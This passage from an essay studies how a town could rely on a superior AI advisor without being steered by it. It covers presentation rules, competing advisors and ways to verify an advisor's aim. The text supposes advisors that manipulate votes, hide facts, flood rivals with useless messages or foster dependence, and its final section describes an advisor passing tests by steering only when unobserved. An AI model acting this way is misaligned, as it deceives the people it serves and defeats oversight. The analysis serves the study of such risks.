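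These trials provide less evidence about an oracle. They compared aids with usual care, not with the same information presented without rules, so the benefit may come from the information itself. An aid that helps patients clarify their values may also influence those values, which researchers then compare with the patients' choices. The developer of a pamphlet also couldn't predict how each reader would react to it.

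### The regress of advice

To choose good rules, the residents need to know how presentation affects people, such as whether readers understand "3 in 100" better than "3%", or whether they favor the option in the left-hand column. The oracle can answer these questions better than anyone, but its advice about the rules could steer the town as easily as its advice about the bridge. The residents could set rules for that advice too, but they would need advice on how to write them, and the best source would again be the oracle.

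One reply is that the town can choose its rules before anyone knows which option they will favour. This works well against human lobbyists, who can't design a rule to help a bridge that nobody has proposed. It works less well against a superior advisor. Suppose the town has to choose between two equally respectable rules, one of which would help the bridge. A town that picks without advice has a 50% chance of picking that one. Now suppose an oracle that wants the bridge recommends a rule ten years earlier, with an 80% chance of foreseeing the vote. If it has to guess when it doesn't foresee the vote, and the town takes its advice, the chance that the rule helps the bridge is

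0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 90%.

The residents should therefore choose their rules early and without the oracle's recommendation. Even then, a rule can favour one kind of option in every vote. For example, a rule that every point must include a number would favour whatever is easiest to measure.

Another reply is that the town can revise its rules after experience, as IPDAS has done. According to Abhyankar and colleagues, the original 2005 IPDAS chapter on balance gave no explicit definition and covered only which options an aid presents. The 2013 version also covered the information about each option, and the 2021 version added that this information should be transparent and based on evidence. But IPDAS could learn from many trials involving thousands of patients. The town will build one bridge or none, and will never see how the vote would have gone under other rules. It can test formats on random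 groups of residents before a vote, but would probably miss a small bias. It could also borrow rules from other towns that had tested them on more people.

The regress is most serious if the town insists on the best possible rules. Residents can see without an expert that both options' costs should be compared over the same period, and that each side's supporters should pick its two points. If they keep to rules whose reasons they understand, they may get clumsier answers than they would under rules the oracle designed, but they won't have to trust the oracle about the rules.

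### Competing advisors

The town could also consult a second advisor. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) examines whether competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant facts when the parties can conceal facts but the decision-maker can verify whatever they report. A well-informed and suspicious decision-maker may not need competition, since she can treat a single party's silence as bad news. Competition isn't generally enough for a less sophisticated decision-maker, but it can be if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

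*Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) restates the condition for full disclosure, which is that at least one party must want the truth known, whatever it is. Suppose one advisor wants the bridge, another wants the ferry, and both know what will happen to rents. If rents will rise, the ferry's advisor will report it. If rents will stay level and the residents fear a rise, the bridge's advisor will tell them rents will stay level. The residents hear the truth either way, even if they know too little to be suspicious of silence.

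Milgrom and Roberts found that competition can also work when the decision-maker tries to serve the parties themselves, as a mediator might. If hiding information leads her to a decision that is worse for the parties overall, at least one of them loses and has a reason to speak up. In other settings, the town needs both competing advisors and its own scepticism.

Competition can even reduce what people learn. In an example from Gentzkow and Kamenica, two companies each sell a drug that has a 20% chance of working well for any given patient. Each company can either reveal which patients its drug works for or reveal nothing. Half the patients always buy whichever drug looks better, while the others buy only if one has more than a 50% chance of working well. The table gives the share of patients who buy from a company.

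| | Rival reveals nothing | Rival reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Company reveals nothing | 25% | 40% |
| Company reveals | 20% | 34% |

Each company sells more by revealing nothing about its drug, whatever its rival does, so patients learn nothing. If the companies colluded, both would reveal the facts and each would sell to 34% of patients. The problem disappears if each company can also reveal the facts about its rival's drug. The town should therefore let both advisors report on both the bridge and the ferry.

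Gentzkow and Kamenica also assume that no party can drown out another with useless messages. A superior advisor could easily do this unless the town limited the length of reports. If the advisors take turns, one may also withhold a fact it would like known because raising it would prompt others to reveal more. The town can reduce this risk by having both advisors submit their reports at the same time.

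Opposed advisors can't report what neither knows. Suppose each has a 10% chance of overlooking an earthquake fault. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that both overlook it is 1%. If they learned from similar data, so that the second overlooks it 80% of the time when the first does, the chance is 8%, only slightly better than with one advisor. The six chatbots that favoured existing policies in the study by Wynes and colleagues differed little from one another, so a user who consulted all six would probably have found the same bias in each.

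A shared aim is equally damaging. If both advisors want the bridge, neither will mention rents. Advisors that disagree about the bridge may still share another aim, such as getting the town to keep consulting them. Neither would then have a reason to tell the residents that they already know enough to decide.

Competition also depends on the residents being able to check what they hear. If one advisor calculates that the piers will last a century and the other says thirty years, most residents can't tell who is right. They may believe the more fluent advisor, or decide that nobody knows and keep the ferry, so the ferry's advisor only has to create confusion. The town can sometimes narrow such a dispute to something a human can test. If both advisors agree that the answer depends on the depth of the bedrock, the engineer can drill a hole. The residents can't use a test like this to decide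 how much to value a daily conversation with a neighbour.

### Verifying an advisor's aim

Rules and rival advisors would matter less if the town could verify that its advisor's aim was neutral. The obvious way to check is to test what the advisor does. Sturgeon and colleagues ran 3,000 tests on each of 25 language models and found low to moderate support for human agency overall. In early trials, the models' multiple-choice answers didn't match their behavior in open conversation, so asking an advisor how it would behave is a poor substitute for watching what it does.

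Even good test results would be evidence about an advisor's behaviour, not its aims. If an advisor steered at random in one answer in a thousand, and the testers recognized steering whenever they saw it, 3,000 tests would have a 95% chance of catching it. But an advisor that could recognize a test might steer only in real votes and so pass all 3,000. Researchers can look inside a model for signs of a hidden preference, as they have with probes, but finding none doesn't prove that none exists. This work may be getting harder. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), a December report from the UK AI Security Institute, found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor frontier models are weakening.

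An advisor's training may be better evidence of its aim than its behaviour is. If the builders can show that training never favoured an answer because of the decision it led to, the town has a reason to expect a neutral aim without relying on how the advisor behaves when observed. But most residents couldn't check the builders' records. They would have to rely on specialists, who would probably need help from AI systems, and someone would have to verify those systems' aims too.
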